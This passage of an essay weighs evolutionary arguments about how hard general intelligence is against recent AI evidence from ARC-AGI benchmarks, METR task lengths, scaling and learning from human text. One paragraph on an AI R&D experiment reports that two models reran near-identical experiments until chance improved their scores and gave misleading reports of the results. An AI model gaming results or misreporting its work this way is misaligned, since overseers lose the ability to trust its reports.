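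Hanson told AI Impacts he thinks several modest improvements to the brain gave humans language and cultural evolution, without any clear difference in architecture. He expects AI to develop through many small innovations too. He points out that the fastest locomotives of each period improved fairly smoothly, and that the few most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations. Citations are weak evidence, because they measure attention rather than how well anything works. Hanson says evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind, and cell counts show little sign of any. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a new architecture. If enlarging an ape's brain was enough to produce human abilities, enlarging an AI system might also bring a sudden gain.

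The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting our ancestors for science or technology, so many easy improvements remained when those abilities began to matter, and progress was fast. AI developers have aimed at useful abilities from the start, so they should produce weaker versions of a powerful system first. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve quickly but without a sudden jump from useless to dominant.

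The evidence on culture supports part of this reply, since human achievements could have grown enormously with little change in individual brains. An AI system that learns from human writing starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, so it doesn't have to cross the same threshold. It might still cross other thresholds, for example if it could pass everything it learned to thousands of copies, or do AI research better than people can.

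The 6 million years are short only in comparison with the rest of evolution. They amount to about 240,000 generations of 25 years, and stone tools changed very slowly for most of that time. Assuming that AI would go through its final 1 percent at the same relative speed would repeat Moravec's mistake of converting geological time into decades. The pace of AI depends on how much additional computing and research improve its abilities, which we can't infer from the interval between apes and humans.

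## What AI systems built by other means add to the evidence

Moravec, Chalmers, and Shulman and Bostrom all wrote before any machine had broad abilities, so their evolutionary argument was a forecast. Engineers have since built machines with broad abilities without simulating evolution. They usually start by training a language model, a large artificial neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. They then reward it for solving problems. The observation selection effect does not bias this evidence, because people would still exist to ask how they evolved even if every AI project had failed.

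### Language, relations and unfamiliar games

If there was a leap between apes and humans, it may have been in language, in reasoning about how things relate to each other, or in learning quickly in unfamiliar settings. Language models write fluent sentences with nested clauses, although nobody built anything like Merge into them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests of the other two abilities.

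In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about five minutes per puzzle. A small model won a 2025 competition with a score of 24 percent, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the higher score. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models have trained on huge numbers of them, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours when the prompt had not explained it.

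ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in a new setting. The solver plays small video games without being told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. A system's score on a level is roughly

(human actions / system's actions)²

so a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 percent. The foundation stops a system after five times the human number of actions, which means that one that finished every level would score at least about 4 percent. The leading models scored below 1 percent in March 2026, so they must have failed most levels outright. Later scores, from the results page and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, rose very quickly:

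| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100 |

Part of the rise came from changes in how the models took the test. OpenAI found that the testing software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and cut off the older part of its history. Letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise its history tripled its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar difference for the next model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9 percent on a setup that preserved its reasoning.

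With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore needed less experience of each game than people did. But the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of its 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game.

In the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that AI reasoning was still tied to knowledge from training, unlike human reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results on the foundation's games a few months later make that look too pessimistic, unless practice on similar games explains them. The foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful. But all the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the foundation does not regard success on them as proof of human-level general intelligence.

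### Long tasks and open-ended work

Human culture may have depended on an ability to carry out long procedures without mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures something similar in models. It estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

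If a mistake is equally likely at any point in a task, the chance of failing in a given hour of work fell from 50 percent to about 2.5 percent. As in the earlier example of a 20-step plan, a system that is more reliable at each step can finish much longer tasks.

The trend in task lengths is more certain than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

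Even so, AI performance on realistic work has improved. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall that their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. They tested newer models on a wider range of their organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. They found that the two leading models met about two thirds of the standards they set for human work.

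Models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI systems are also weak at invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent human method, unknown to both models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After a correction for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of that improvement, apparently by reusing older ideas, and Fable's achieved none. Both models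 reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports of the results were misleading. Newer models still did not match the human method, although they had probably read about it during training.

This is a shortcoming, because general intelligence includes the ability to solve new problems. But the models had to match a human project that had already succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method also fail, and the experiment does not measure how often a researcher with the same resources would have done better.

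### How much came from scale alone

Cell counts suggest that the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, and Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute human abilities to greater capacity for processing information. Engineers can roughly test this idea with AI, because they can enlarge a network without changing its design.

From 2019 to 2024, AI developers mostly kept the transformer, a network design from 2017, and increased its size, training text and computation. The ARC Prize Foundation recounts that scores on many tests kept rising with no further change in architecture. This supports the capacity view, because one general design gained many abilities that nobody had built in separately.

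Scale was not enough for every ability. Language models that answer immediately still did poorly in 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of grid puzzles that people solve in about 30 seconds each. Models improved when they began to reason at length before answering. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited processing for each word it produces. If it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back, it can use the same layers many times, much as loops let an insect's brain reuse its neurons. Researchers found in 2022 that prompting models to write out such steps improved their reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which appeared from late 2024, did much better on ARC-AGI-1 by reasoning this way.

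François Chollet designed these puzzles to defeat memorisation, so they are an especially hard test of whether scale alone is enough. Even so, the history of AI best fits a mixed account of human intelligence, in which greater capacity was important but also needed a modest change in how the brain used it. Studies of human skulls and cell counts could easily miss such a change. Engineers found a comparable change for AI within a few years, but this doesn't tell us how easily mutations could produce one in an ape.

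The comparison is also seriously flawed because engineers usually give larger networks more training text, while an animal with a larger brain does not automatically get more experience. A longer childhood would provide more experience, so some of the apparent effect of size in AI may correspond to longer learning in humans.

AI also shows how steady progress can look like a leap. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect within a few months, while the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, kept growing at a fairly regular exponential rate. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement in understanding can therefore raise the score greatly.

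### The objection that AI inherits what evolution produced

Language models learn from the writing of humans, who already had general intelligence. The main objection to using these models as evidence is that they start with the products of evolution and culture, so they do not show how easily those products could arise.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, discussed the limits of language models with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Sutton regards intelligence as the ability to adjust one's actions to obtain more reward. Squirrels have this ability, and he thinks that understanding a squirrel's mind would take researchers almost all the way to human-level AI. In his view, animals learn mainly by trial and error and by predicting what will happen next, with imitation secondary, whereas language models begin by imitating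 human writing. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, partly agrees. He calls language models "ghosts" because they are statistical distillations of human documents, and says they relate to animals as planes do to birds. But he doubts that animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, while a network with random connections would only twitch. Evolution has prepared the zebra's brain. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called training on human text "our crappy evolution" because it prepares a language model in a similar way.

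The objection especially weakens the use of AI as evidence for the hardness premise. Even if language or cumulative culture took extraordinary luck to evolve, human writing would still contain the results, and a machine could learn from them. Fluent language models therefore show that a general network can learn language from a very large number of examples, but not that a species without language would be likely to develop it.

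Success in building general AI can be much weaker evidence for Non-hard Intelligence if the engineers used human writing. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers who used no human data would have a 60 percent chance of building general AI under Non-hard Intelligence and a 6 percent chance under Hard Intelligence. Their success would favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10 to 1. If human writing raises the second chance to 50 percent and leaves the first unchanged, the same success favours Non-hard Intelligence by only 1.2 to 1.

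ARC-AGI-3 doesn't remove this problem. Its games contain no language or cultural symbols, but the models that play them learned from human text beforehand.

Rewards for correct answers are a partial exception. A model that learns from whether its program runs or its calculation is right may gain information that was not in human writing. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Training with these rewards still starts from a network that has learned from people, so while it shows that machines can go beyond their human examples, it does not show that they could have done without them.

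An agent that learned only from its own experience would be a cleaner test. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from experience rather than from people. If such an agent developed broad abilities without human data, that would be much better evidence that general intelligence is easy to reach. A failure would be harder to interpret, because natural selection acted on many more animals over a much longer time.

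### Why engineers may not need to repeat the steps

Engineers don't have to show that intelligence would arise again, because they can use existing human writing. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but helped build modern civilisation. He expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors that learn much as Sutton recommends.

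This is convincing as an answer about engineering. The largest training runs of 2026 produced systems with broad abilities using a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor. If those abilities depend on human writing, engineers on a planet without intelligent life could not copy the method, but that makes no practical difference on Earth. The results therefore directly support the conclusion of the evolutionary argument, even if the hardness premise is false.

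These systems don't yet establish the whole conclusion, which concerns machines that match people in virtually every domain. Human data could also be less useful for teaching the abilities they still lack. Good researchers often can't explain how they choose a promising question, so their writing may reveal little about how to do it, and no program can quickly check whether they chose well. If people acquired this kind of judgment through a rare accident of evolution, engineers might still have to work out for themselves how to produce much of it.
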